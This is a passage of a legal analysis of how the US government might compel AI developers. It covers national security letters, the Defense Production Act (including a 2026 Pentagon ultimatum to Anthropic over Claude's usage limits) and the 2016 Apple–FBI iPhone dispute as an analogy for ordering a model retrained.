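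The FBI responded on the day of publication. In its *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007), it called the letters an "indispensable investigative tool", which matched what agents had told the auditors. It also banned exigent letters, built a new tracking database and tightened legal review. A year later, in *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008), the Inspector General reported real progress but thought it too early to tell whether the fixes would work. The Inspector General's *Review of the FBI's Use of Exigent Letters and Other Requests* (2010) then showed that the informal requests had been more widespread than the office first knew, and that the FBI had used them to obtain the phone records of reporters at the Washington Post and the New York Times.

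The numbers have since fallen. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Letters | Requests in them |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11,158 | 32,946 |
| 2024 | 10,854 | 37,267 |
| 2025 | 8,865 | 29,203 |

According to the Justice Department's report to Congress (2026), the FBI made 7,519 requests about 1,962 Americans and 14,004 about 3,819 foreigners in 2025. The remaining 7,680 requests sought only the identity behind an account, so the FBI often didn't know whether the person was American.

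No judge looks at a letter unless its recipient complains, but the same report gives a rough idea of what advance review might change. In 2025 the government proposed 257 applications to the FISC for wiretaps and physical searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, and denied 18 in whole or in part, so it changed or rejected more than a third. The comparison is imperfect because wiretapping is far more intrusive than collecting phone bills.

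### Does secrecy disable the other limits?

Merrill argued against gag orders anonymously in the Washington Post in March 2007. He had watched Congress debate the renewal of the Patriot Act and could not tell any member what had happened to him. Four Connecticut librarians were in the same position. The government fought to keep them quiet during the debate and gave up a few weeks after the president signed the renewal.

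The general argument is that a gagged company can't rally the public, customers who don't know about a letter can't sue, and legislators who hear from neither have to rely on the agency for their facts. If all three claims are right, a gag weakens every check except the company's willingness to go to court.

A gagged company can criticize the law in general terms, but it can't rally the public by offering its own case as evidence. The official reply is that companies can now publish how many letters they receive. They may report NSLs separately in bands of 500 or 1,000, or combine them with FISA orders and use narrower bands of 250 or 100. The public can learn something about a giant phone company from these figures, but almost nothing about a small firm, because the lowest band starts at zero and a firm with one letter publishes the same "0–499" as a firm with 400. The bands also don't reveal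 what the FBI asked for, which was the interesting part of Merrill's letter.

Reciprocal notice doesn't help customers much, since only the recipient of a letter can use it, and a company has little reason to spend money fighting a gag that protects it from awkward questions. Some firms do object, and some publish letters once the gag ends, as Yahoo did with three of them in 2016, but by then the FBI has had the records for years. The gag does keep customers from suing, but the law on records is the larger obstacle. Even a customer who learned of a letter the same day would have a weak constitutional claim to records that belong to the company.

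The reply is much stronger on informing legislators. Congress ordered the audit, the auditors read files that no outsider could see, and the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing, *Misuse of Patriot Act Powers* (2007), 12 days after publication. Neither a lawsuit nor a transparency report would have uncovered the exigent letters, and the phone companies hadn't complained. The audit has limits as a model. It arrived a year after Congress renewed the powers, and the figures that committees received in the meantime were wrong. It also needed an inspector general with some independence. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, though not the Justice Department's.

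So gags have delayed the other limits more than they have disabled them. The auditors described exigent letters four years after the first one went out, and Merrill's full story took 11 years to come out. Delay matters less when the state demands phone records than it would if the state took something it could not give back.

### What a letter could get from an AI developer

Suppose the FBI becomes interested in the Houston customer with whom the Mombasa broker shared his chatbot conversation. She is American, but the FBI can still use a national security letter to demand her records if it is investigating the smuggling as terrorism or spying and the records are relevant.

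The developer could first argue that Section 2709 doesn't cover it. The section applies to services that let people send and receive communications. Unlike Section 702, it has no category for services that store and process data, which most naturally describes a hosted chatbot, and Congress added the broad 2024 equipment clause only to FISA. The argument is therefore stronger against a national security letter than against a Section 702 directive, though features for sharing or sending messages would weaken it in either case. No court has publicly decided the question.

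If the law does cover the developer, the next dispute would be over which records it must hand over. One part of Section 2709 requires providers to supply transactional records, but the part on what the FBI may request lists only name, address, length of service and toll billing records. In 2008 the Justice Department's own lawyers read that list as essentially complete, and several large internet companies stopped providing more. The FBI asked Congress to add transactional records to the list. In June 2016 the Senate voted 58 to 38 in favor, two votes short of the 60 needed.

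| What the developer holds on the Houston customer | Can a letter reach it? |
|---|---|
| Name, address, dates of service | Yes |
| Payment details, sign-up email | Disputed; the FBI could send a separate letter to her bank |
| Login times and internet addresses | Disputed |
| Prompts, replies, uploaded files, saved "memories" | No, these are content |
| An internal flag such as "asked about export controls" | Probably not |

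The last row covers labels that AI developers' automated checks give accounts based on what their users ask about. Phone companies have no counterpart. The labels summarize the meaning of users' messages, and federal law defines the contents of a message to include information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". But a label looks like an account record, and an agent might ask for it anyway. A junior employee might then send it, much as providers sent the FBI voice messages and emails it had no right to in the cases the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reviewed.

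A national security letter cannot compel a developer to hand over model weights, give the government priority access or retrain a model. It can demand only existing records about a customer, and the developer's own technology is not such a record. The gag covers only the letter and what the FBI asked for. A government that wanted the weights in secret would need another law to demand them and another basis for secrecy, such as a sealed court order or classification.

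## Supplying the state: the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act might let the Pentagon obtain the use of a developer's model, which the FBI can't demand with a national security letter. Surveillance law mostly gives officials access to a company's information about its customers, while this statute lets them buy the company's products ahead of other buyers.

### Four powers

One sentence in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* gives the president three of the Act's powers. He can require firms to perform contracts he considers necessary for national defense before any others. To secure that priority, he can make "any person he finds to be capable of their performance" accept such contracts. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Congress added "services" to the allocation clause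 only in 1991. Without that word, the clause would be a poor fit for a hosted model, which customers use without receiving a copy.

The priority and acceptance powers don't extend to contracts of employment, so a developer's engineers stay free to quit.

Title VII lets the president obtain information he considers necessary "to the enforcement or the administration of" the Act. Officials must usually keep that information confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same report says the Act's definition of national defense includes energy, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The work of the hypothetical agency with a backlog of smugglers' messages would probably fall within that definition.

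Presidents delegate most of this authority. The Commerce Department administers the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations and lets the Pentagon and some other agencies place rated orders themselves. An order rated DO takes priority over all unrated orders, and an order rated DX, a rating the government reserves for a few top programs, also takes priority over DO orders. A firm that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order, so a developer that rents its chips would pass the same obligation to its cloud provider.

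Commerce keeps the allocation power for most industrial goods and services. It can make a firm reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet, order it to divert a service from one use to another, or cap how much of a material anyone may use for a given purpose. In 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth's department could send Anthropic a rated order by itself, but an allocation order would have needed Commerce or the president.

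### Grounds for refusal

FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* restates the basic duty. A firm must accept every rated order and fill it regardless of its other business, and it may not charge more or impose different terms than it does for comparable unrated orders.

The firm must reject an order if it can't deliver by the date specified, and it must offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also reject an order that would disrupt rated orders of equal or higher grade that it has already accepted. It can't reject an order because of bookings by ordinary customers.

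In other cases, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) makes refusal optional. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a firm may reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, if the firm doesn't supply the item or perform the service, or if the firm makes the item only for its own use and hasn't sold it in the past two years. The last ground would cover a model that a developer uses internally and has never released.

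A firm that willfully disobeys commits a crime punishable by up to one year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would raise the fine to $100,000, which is still trivial for a frontier developer, whose executives would worry far more about prison. The firm can ask Commerce for a hardship exception but must keep complying while it waits for an answer.

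A firm that complies with an order under the Act is immune from damages for anything it did, or failed to do, as a result, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This immunity doesn't expire with the rest of the Act, and Haynes Boone counted it among the provisions that survived when the Act lapsed in 2025. But it also takes away the best argument a reluctant developer could make to the government, that its other customers would sue.

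The Act also bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would cause real hardship to civilian buyers. The Congressional Research Service treats this finding as a condition on any use of the priority and allocation powers, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* relied on a similar reading when it argued that the government could not demand model weights. But the text requires the finding only for control of the "general distribution" of a "material". An order that one developer serve one agency first doesn't control the civilian market, so the president could probably issue it without this finding.

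Even where the finding is required, it isn't hard to make. In March 2020 President Trump found, in one sentence of an executive order, that protective equipment and ventilators met the criteria.

### A rated order for chips

Suppose the agency with the smuggling backlog sends a developer a DO-rated order for 10,000 chips for 90 days, at the $3 per chip-hour that commercial customers pay. The developer has 50,000 chips serving customers, who keep 46,000 of them busy. (The numbers are invented, and real demand rises and falls through the day.)

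| Chips used by | Before the order | During the order |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | 0 | 10,000 |
| Paying customers | 46,000 | 40,000 |
| Nobody | 4,000 | 0 |

The idle chips cover part of the order. The remaining 6,000 come from the chips serving customers, a cut of about 13 percent. The developer decides who bears the cut, and could slow everyone's replies or cancel a few large contracts. If it were using other chips for a training run, it could switch those to serving customers, who would then notice no change.

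In the short run the developer gains $25.9 million, because the agency pays $64.8 million for 21.6 million chip-hours and the lost customer business comes to $38.9 million. But the displaced customers had been paying about $158 million a year. If a third of that business moves to a rival for a year, the developer loses about $53 million, twice what it gained. The shield stops those customers from suing but doesn't protect the developer from this loss.

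A second agency then sends a DO order for 45,000 chips on the same dates. Only 40,000 remain after the first agency's share, so the developer has to turn the order down and offer the earliest dates it can manage. If the second order carried a DX rating, the developer would have to accept it and take chips from the first agency.

Giving government orders priority works well for a government in a hurry, and a developer with spare capacity can tolerate it. It would be far more disruptive for a developer with no spare capacity, or for one whose government orders grew until they used most of its chips. The statute does not limit how much of a firm's output rated orders can take.

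### From copper to training runs

During the Korean War, the government used allocation to run much of the economy. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which began in 1951, officials divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminum each quarter and served military programs first. For a time the statute also had provisions on slaughtering livestock and allocating meat. Congress removed these in June 1953 and confined the remaining powers mostly to defense production. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress also let four whole parts of the Act expire, including the power to requisition property.

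Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that the government had barely used the allocation power since then. The main exception came in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) barred exports of certain masks, respirators and gloves without its approval.

The government has never stopped issuing rated orders. The Defense Department has said it places around 300,000 a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies, and few make news because the suppliers want the business. The government also uses the Act without compelling anyone. The second Trump administration has used loans and purchases under the Act to expand mining and energy production, and Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* describes voluntary agreements that let weapons makers cooperate where antitrust law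 might otherwise prevent it.

The best-known modern order went to General Motors. On March 27, 2020, Trump directed his health secretary to use the Act to make the company accept and prioritize contracts for ventilators. General Motors was already preparing to build them in Indiana with Ventec, a small manufacturer, and Trump accused it of wasting time. In April the government signed a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, and the company delivered them by about the end of the summer.

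The order for General Motors to make ventilators is a weak precedent for compelling a firm to build something it doesn't normally make. The company had chosen to do the work before the order arrived and never objected, so no judge considered whether the government could have forced it.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, used the information power instead. It required reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The companies had to describe how they protected the model's weights and what their own testers found when they tried to make the model misbehave. The administration reasoned that it needed this information to ensure that safe and reliable AI would be available for national defense. Republicans called this overreach. President Trump revoked the order on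 January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. No court had ruled on the order by then.

Rozenshtein thinks this precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all, but that a duty to file reports is very different from a duty to supply the product.

### The February 2026 ultimatum

On Tuesday, February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, which would allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic was willing to keep selling to the military, but not to drop two limits it had maintained since entering the defense market, which barred the use of Claude in autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance. Hegseth said he would invoke the Act if the company refused.

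The Pentagon had a serious argument. Laws, and officers accountable for obeying them, already govern the military, and a supplier that can forbid a lawful mission has a kind of veto that no voter gave it. Anthropic's supporters answered that there was little law on the matter. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a promise to follow the law offers little assurance where Congress "has not meaningfully legislated". Rozenshtein also blames Congress, and thinks the dispute would never have arisen if lawmakers had set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

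Anthropic refused. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported the following Monday that the Pentagon had never invoked the Act. The Pentagon instead punished the company with a supply chain risk designation, an official finding that a supplier endangers government systems.

The department's reasons for choosing that route are partly guesswork. An order would probably have forced the government to defend, within days, powers that courts had hardly examined. Competitors were also accepting the Pentagon's terms, with Elon Musk's xAI reportedly doing so even for classified work, so the department would have struggled to show that it needed Claude in particular. And once officials had called Anthropic a danger to the supply chain, they could hardly also call its product essential, a contradiction Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline.

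The threat alone did not give Hegseth the leverage that Baker thinks such powers can provide. But Anthropic is only one case, and the firms that agreed before anyone threatened them are harder to count.

### First place in the queue

The ultimatum never became a written order, so nobody outside the government knows exactly what an order would have required. The possible requirements range from almost certainly lawful to probably unlawful.

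If the agency only wants the existing model ahead of other customers, the plain words of the statute and decades of practice are enough. A developer could do little except contest the delivery date or point to earlier rated orders. But priority alone would have been useless to Hegseth, because a rated order gets the buyer the same product on the same terms. The Pentagon would have received the model before other customers but still couldn't have used it for surveillance.

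### The same model without the usage policy

The government can argue that only the contract changes. It could order the change by writing its own terms into a rated order, or by issuing an allocation order and relying on the Act's phrase "upon such conditions".

A supplier can reject a rated order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic applies its usage policy to its customers generally, so it could argue that the Pentagon was refusing terms that everyone else accepts. The government could reasonably reply that the policy looks negotiable, because since 2024 Anthropic has let selected agencies use Claude for some work that the general policy restricts, such as analyzing foreign intelligence. The Commerce Department could also direct the company to accept the order.

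The allocation route looks better for the government on the statute alone. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks neither side has a "slam dunk", and Rozenshtein gives the government a slight edge.

Commerce's regulations are much more restrictive and probably cancel that advantage for now. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials may use allocation only when supply is too short for the priority system to meet defense needs, or when priorities alone would badly disrupt the civilian economy. They must also spread allocation orders fairly among suppliers. A dispute over contract terms is not a shortage, and an order aimed at the one company that had refused would be hard to call fair distribution. *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* (eCFR, 2026) bars a firm that receives such an order from imposing terms that differ from those it had before. The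 rule is meant to stop firms from punishing the government with worse terms, but read literally it leaves the firm's old usage policy in place.

The government could answer that regulations can't shrink what Congress granted, and that Commerce can rewrite them. Commerce can, but the statute directs agencies to make these rules through ordinary public notice and comment. Officials can sometimes skip that process for good cause, but a deadline the government itself created would be a weak justification. The process would at least give a developer time and let the public learn what the government was planning.

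### A retrained model

Suppose the contract changes, but the model still declines to profile people because it was trained to. The agency then orders a version without that limit.

Rozenshtein regards this as much closer to ordering a new product. That raises the main disagreement about the Act, which is whether the government can make firms accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily supply. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it can. Baker disagrees, writing that if Congress had meant that, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

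The Act's text supports the government more than Baker's remark suggests. The test for forced acceptance is whether the president finds a firm *capable* of the work, and a developer that trained a model can plainly train it again. The Act's definition of services also includes the development of a "critical technology item", which might describe a retrained model. But the power to force acceptance exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which is easier to read as stopping a firm from avoiding a priority order by declining it than as letting the president commission whatever a firm could make. The regulation that lets a firm reject orders for a service it doesn't perform also supports Baker.

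That last defense depends on what the developer already sells. Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security customers in June 2025 and said they refuse less often when working with classified material. Many developers also adjust models for corporate clients. The government could therefore argue that these developers already do custom training and that it merely wants a different customization. A developer that had never tailored a model for anyone would have a stronger defense.

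The order would also be hard to enforce. Retraining requires judgment at every step, and if the result were mediocre, a prosecutor would have trouble proving that the developer had failed on purpose. The developer could raise its free-speech objection as well.

### A copy of the weights

The government's best argument is that model weights are goods. The Act lets the president allocate materials, which it defines to include products and technical information that goes with their use. An agency that handles classified messages has a legitimate reason to want the model on its own machines, since it can't send those messages to a company's servers.

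The scarcity argument in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* doesn't directly defeat an order to give one agency a copy of a model, because that order doesn't change the civilian market. The argument is stronger under the Commerce Department's rule that allocation is for shortages, because the government would have to explain what was in short supply when the developer could copy the file at almost no cost.

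The developer has stronger objections than scarcity. It sells access to the model but keeps the model file, so it could reject a rated order for the file as an item that it makes only for its own use. A permanent copy also looks like property that the state has taken, and Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. Officials who want outright control of a firm's property need some other authority, a problem President Truman faced when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

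Officials might try to get around these objections by using the information power, which lets them inspect a firm's property as well as its records, and arguing that they need the weights in order to inspect them. But the inspection must serve the administration of the Act, and running the model on smugglers' messages would be using the product. A demand for the weights is the weakest of the government's claims under the text, except where the developer already delivers weights to customers. For example, a firm that licenses its models to banks to run on their own servers would struggle to argue to the Pentagon that it doesn't supply weights.

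### After the tariff ruling

Courts can read a broad statute narrowly when the government claims extensive powers under it. The major questions doctrine formalizes this practice by requiring clear authorization from Congress. On February 20, 2026, four days before Hegseth's ultimatum, the Supreme Court struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein cites the ruling as an example of the doctrine and of why courts might resist a sweeping reading of the Defense Production Act.

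The ruling is less reliable protection than that suggests. Six justices agreed that a power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. The three liberal justices reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with two others, argued that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs, and a government defending a military order would use his reasoning.

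Unlike the tariff law, which never mentioned tariffs, the Defense Production Act expressly authorizes the president to make firms accept orders. A developer would therefore have to argue that the Act doesn't cover the kind of compulsion involved, and that argument gets stronger as the demand moves away from existing products. The doctrine doesn't help against an order to serve the government first. It gives some help against imposed contract terms, because the phrase "upon such conditions" is broad but vague. It gives more help against demands to retrain a model or hand over its weights, because the Act doesn't expressly authorize the president to order a firm to redesign its product or give it away.

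The government would probably reply that one order to one company lacks vast economic significance. That reply seems weaker than it first appears, because the size of the claim depends on the theory behind it. If a power to allocate services includes a power to change what they do, officials could use it on a search engine or a bank's fraud software as easily as on Claude. A judge troubled by that prospect could reject the theory without the major questions doctrine, since "allocate" is an odd word for "alter". The three liberal justices did not rely on the doctrine either.

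### Expiry and reform

Congress extended the Act from September 30 to December 11, 2026, through a clause in the stopgap law that funds the government, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) shows. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the stopgap by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and it became law in the first days of September. At the start of December the Act was still in force, with ten days left and no longer-term renewal in sight.

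The Act's expiry dates do little to limit the state. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, and the powers were restored after both lapses of the past 40 years. The longer lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, through the Gulf War. During that time the government relied on the Selective Service Act, the draft law, which also lets it place compulsory orders with industry.

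In June, House members offered two competing renewals of the Defense Production Act as amendments to the annual defense bill. Palmer (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed a plain extension to September 2031. The other amendment would rewrite the act along the lines of H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, which the House Financial Services Committee had approved 41 to 0 in April. By mid-November the defense bill was in doubt because Democrats had won both chambers and would take over in January, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

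H.R. 7688 would also run to 2031, but it would let the president use the priority and allocation powers only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would be a real restriction, but it is less clear how much it would protect a developer, since the president can declare a national emergency himself. The Pentagon would also want one in force at all times, because its routine rated orders would otherwise have no legal basis. Still, the government would have to connect the order to the emergency, and a disagreement about a usage policy would be an unusual basis for one.

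The bill mentions AI directly only where it creates a subcommittee on emerging technology, which would study how AI and five other fields affect national defense. A less noticed provision that could matter more to chatbot users would bar the president from using the Act's information-gathering power to obtain sensitive personal information, so officials couldn't use a survey of the AI industry to collect people's chats.

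Liccardo's proposal addressed the Anthropic dispute directly. Axios reported in March that he would offer an amendment to the Act forbidding federal agencies to retaliate against AI vendors, and his statement described protection for developers who limit the use of risky technology to protect Americans. Retaliation would be hard to define. An agency that ordered the unrestricted model could say it was only buying what it needed, and a judge would have to determine why it had chosen the one firm that refused.

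## Writing new software on order: Apple and the FBI in 2016

The Defense Production Act gives the government doubtful support for ordering a developer to retrain a model, because the developer would have to build something it doesn't sell. In 2016 the FBI used a much older and vaguer law to try to make Apple write new software, and Rozenshtein considers the dispute the closest analogy to forced retraining. It lasted six weeks and ended without a ruling.

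### The phone and the order

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police the same day. FBI agents with a search warrant found an iPhone 5c in a car. It belonged to Farook's employer, San Bernardino County, which consented to the search, but nobody alive knew the passcode. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the phone had a feature that erased its data after ten wrong guesses.

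On February 16, 2016, prosecutors asked a federal court to order Apple to help. They applied *ex parte*, meaning that the judge heard only from them, and magistrate judge Sheri Pym signed the order the same day. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required help that would do three things:

1. bypass or disable the erase feature;
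2. let the FBI enter guesses electronically instead of tapping them in by hand;
3. remove any delay between guesses that the software added on purpose.

A computer could then try every code. According to Apple's security guide at the time, the hardware itself took about 80 milliseconds to check each guess, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 13 minutes, and all one million six-digit codes about 22 hours.

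The order suggested that Apple write a special version of its operating software that would load into the phone's temporary memory, leave the stored data unchanged and run only on Farook's phone. Apple would also have to *sign* it, which means adding the cryptographic mark an iPhone requires before it will run software. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises and give the FBI remote access, use another method if the government agreed, and state its reasonable costs. It had five business days to object that the work was unreasonably burdensome.

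### Refusal and withdrawal

Until recently, Apple had unlocked iPhones under court order, doing so at least 70 times and even giving agents the wording for the orders (Orenstein, 2016, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist*). Those phones ran older software that Apple could get past with tools it already had. From 2014, with iOS 8, Apple tied the encryption to the user's passcode and kept no way to unlock the phones itself.

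Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, published an open letter of refusal within hours of the order. On February 19, before Apple had filed its objections, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) asked Pym to enforce the order. Apple moved to vacate it on February 25. MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016) quotes Apple's complaint that the government wanted to "conscript and commandeer" the company.

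Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten people two to four weeks, or 12 to 40 weeks of one person's time. That was trivial for a company with 100,000 employees, and Apple's main worry was the next order. ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order* quotes the company's prediction that another prosecutor would ask for the same thing within "a matter of days".

Apple also accused the government of going to court because it couldn't get what it wanted from Congress. Fortune (2016) quotes Apple's claim that the FBI had invoked terrorism "to cut off debate". Apple had some evidence for this. In its reply brief, Apple (2016) cited an August 2015 email by Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, which the Washington Post had published. Litt called the mood in Congress very hostile but said it could turn after a terrorist attack in which encryption had hindered the police,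 and he saw value in "keeping our options open". The San Bernardino attack came less than four months later.

Pym set a hearing for March 22. On March 21 the government asked to postpone it because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. On March 28 the government reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple. The next day Pym (2016), in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, canceled her order and denied both sides' motions as moot. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the outside party was Azimuth Security, a small Australian hacking firm.

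### The All Writs Act

An order under the All Writs Act must help the court exercise a power it already has, must be "necessary or appropriate" to that end, and must be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Even then, the judge may decline to issue it. In the Apple cases, the government sought orders to help carry out search warrants. An agency without a warrant or other court case can't use the Act, so the hypothetical agency with its backlog of foreign messages would need another legal basis.

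The leading decision on compelling private companies to assist investigators is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI wanted to install pen registers, devices that record the numbers a phone dials, in an illegal gambling investigation. The phone company told the agents which wires to use but refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to install the devices out of sight. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the company to cooperate. It reasoned that the gamblers were using the company's own lines and that the FBI had no other way to carry out the surveillance discreetly. It also noted that the company was a regulated utility, used pen registers itself, and would be paid for minimal work.

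Lower courts have drawn three factors from that reasoning: how closely the company is connected to the matter, how heavy the burden is, and whether its help is necessary. The FBI and Apple disagreed about all of them.

### Closeness

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) argues that Apple was closer to the case than the phone company had been. Apple licensed the phone's software instead of selling it, sent the phone updates and had backed up some of its data as late as October 2015. Most importantly, only Apple could sign software for it. Unlike the phone company, which had never designed its lines to keep the FBI out, Apple had designed the barriers that now blocked the warrant.

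Apple replied that it didn't own or hold the phone, had no existing way to reach the data and had nothing to do with the crime, which had ended months earlier. It also argued that a software license couldn't tie a manufacturer to every later use of its product.

The signing argument is the government's best, because Apple had chosen to remain the only company that could approve the iPhone's software. But the argument would apply equally to cars, televisions and anything else that accepts only its maker's updates, so it would treat many companies as closely connected to other people's crimes. A developer that hosts its own chatbot would find it harder than Apple did to argue that it is too far removed from a crime, because the suspect's conversations run through computers that the developer operates, much as the gamblers' calls ran through the phone company's lines.

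### Burden

In assessing the burden on Apple, the government counted little besides labor, which it offered to pay for. It cited *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 decision binding on Pym, in which the federal appeals court for the western states let a judge make a phone company program twelve computers to trace calls. Apple answered that the "programming" in that case consisted of a technician typing at a teletype, that the phone companies already used the tracing capability themselves, and that the judges had called their holding narrow. Apple seems right, because switching on an existing feature is a different kind of work from designing, testing and validating a new one.

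Apple and the U.S. Department of Justice also disagreed about how dangerous the software would be. The department argued that the software would carry the phone's unique identifier, and that a thief who changed the identifier would invalidate the signature and make the file useless. Apple's engineer Erik Neuenschwander answered that once the software existed, adapting it to another phone would probably take only minutes. Both points can be true, because a thief would need Apple's signing key and Apple already has it. Each later order would therefore take Apple almost no labor, which would weaken its argument that complying was too burdensome. The FBI's director, James Comey, told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts in future cases.

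The government thought judges should weigh each order on its own and ignore future ones. That makes sense for a bill that someone will pay, but less so when the harm is having a standing capability that every prosecutor knows about.

A footnote in the government's brief matters more for AI than the argument about labor. Prosecutors wrote that they hadn't demanded Apple's source code and signing key because they thought Apple would like that even less, but that handing them over might be an alternative if Apple preferred to do less work. They cited a 2014 appeals decision upholding contempt sanctions against a company that had resisted orders, including one to hand over its private encryption key. Apple called this a threat with "catastrophic" implications. An AI developer that refuses to retrain a model could expect the government to propose taking the weights instead, because an agency with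 the weights and some skilled staff can do the retraining itself.

### Necessity

On March 10 the government told Pym that the undisputed evidence showed the FBI couldn't unlock the phone without Apple. Eighteen days later it reported that it had accessed the data.

Apple also blamed the FBI for having the county reset the password to Farook's cloud account just after the attack, which ruled out a fresh backup. Comey had told Congress on March 1 that this was a mistake. The government argued in its brief that a backup would never have worked, because agents found the phone switched off and a phone in that state won't back itself up until someone enters the passcode. It added that some data, such as the record of recent keystrokes, exists only on the device.

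In March 2018 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that the FBI had told the truth about being unable to open the phone. It found no evidence that the bureau could do so when Comey testified in February and March 2016 or when prosecutors filed their papers. But the FBI hadn't tried everything it could. The unit responsible for the phone had not asked for help from the bureau's Remote Operations Unit, which specializes in hacking. That unit's chief learned of the problem at a meeting on February 11, five days before the application, and started calling vendors. One had been working on a technique for months and was about 90 percent finished.

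Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had worried that the head of the first unit preferred a court victory over Apple to a technical solution, according to the Inspector General. The unit head was unhappy when the vendor's success ended the case. The Inspector General blamed poor communication and did not find that anyone had deliberately hidden a solution.

An honest claim of necessity can therefore be weak evidence, because the officials making it may not have asked everyone who could do the work. A judge who hears only from the government has no good way to find out whether they did. Pym issued her order on an agent's sworn statement. The weakness of the claim became clear only because Apple fought the order long enough for the vendor to finish its method of unlocking the phone.

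Something similar happened in Brooklyn, where prosecutors seeking help with a drug suspect's iPhone told Judge Orenstein in October 2015 that agents couldn't bypass the passcode. Three months earlier, in a different case in the same court, prosecutors had written that the Department of Homeland Security had a tool that could bypass the passcode on the phone in that case. Asked about the discrepancy, they said that whether the tool worked varied from phone to phone and that using it risked erasing the data. Their explanation may well have been right, but Orenstein still found that they had failed to prove they needed Apple's help.

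A judge considering an order against an AI developer could ask more specific questions than Pym did. The judge could ask whether the agency has tried a rival's model or one whose weights anyone can download, whether it has asked other agencies, and who looked for alternatives and for how long.

### The Brooklyn ruling

Magistrate judge James Orenstein had received the Brooklyn application on October 8, 2015, and declined to rule without hearing from Apple. The phone belonged to Jun Feng, a methamphetamine dealer. It ran iOS 7, so Apple could have unlocked it without writing new software. Feng pleaded guilty three weeks after the application, but the government persisted, arguing that evidence on the phone might still identify his customers and suppliers.

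Orenstein refused the order on February 29, 2016, during the San Bernardino dispute. He thought all three factors favored Apple, but he rested the decision mainly on the Act's requirement that an order be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The government took this phrase to mean that a court may order anything no statute forbids. Orenstein imagined the president sending Congress a bill to authorize such orders and every member voting against it. On the government's reading, a court could still issue the orders the next day, because Congress would have rejected the power without prohibiting it. He found this result absurd and doubted that it was constitutional, since it would let judges give the executive a power that legislators had refused.

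He then found that Congress had considered the matter and chosen not to grant the power. The main evidence was the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which makes phone carriers build networks that police can tap but exempts "information services". For years, officials had discussed expanding it. On the day prosecutors filed the Brooklyn application, Comey told the Senate that the administration was not seeking legislation.

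One weakness of the argument is that bills fail for many reasons, and Orenstein himself conceded that inaction alone proves little. The government also fairly replied that CALEA covers intercepting communications in transit and limits only the authority that CALEA itself grants. But later events strengthened Orenstein's position. In April 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a draft bill that would have required companies to make data readable on a court's order, and it did not advance. A similar bill failed in 2020. Britain and Australia, by contrast, passed laws that let the government demand such help by notice, and Apple later fought a British notice.

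Orenstein's reasoning may apply even better to an AI developer than to Apple. CALEA defines an information service as one that offers a capability for, among other things, "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" information via telecommunications. A hosted chatbot fits that definition almost word for word, whereas he had to rely on iTunes and iMessage to fit Apple in.

### The Act since 2016

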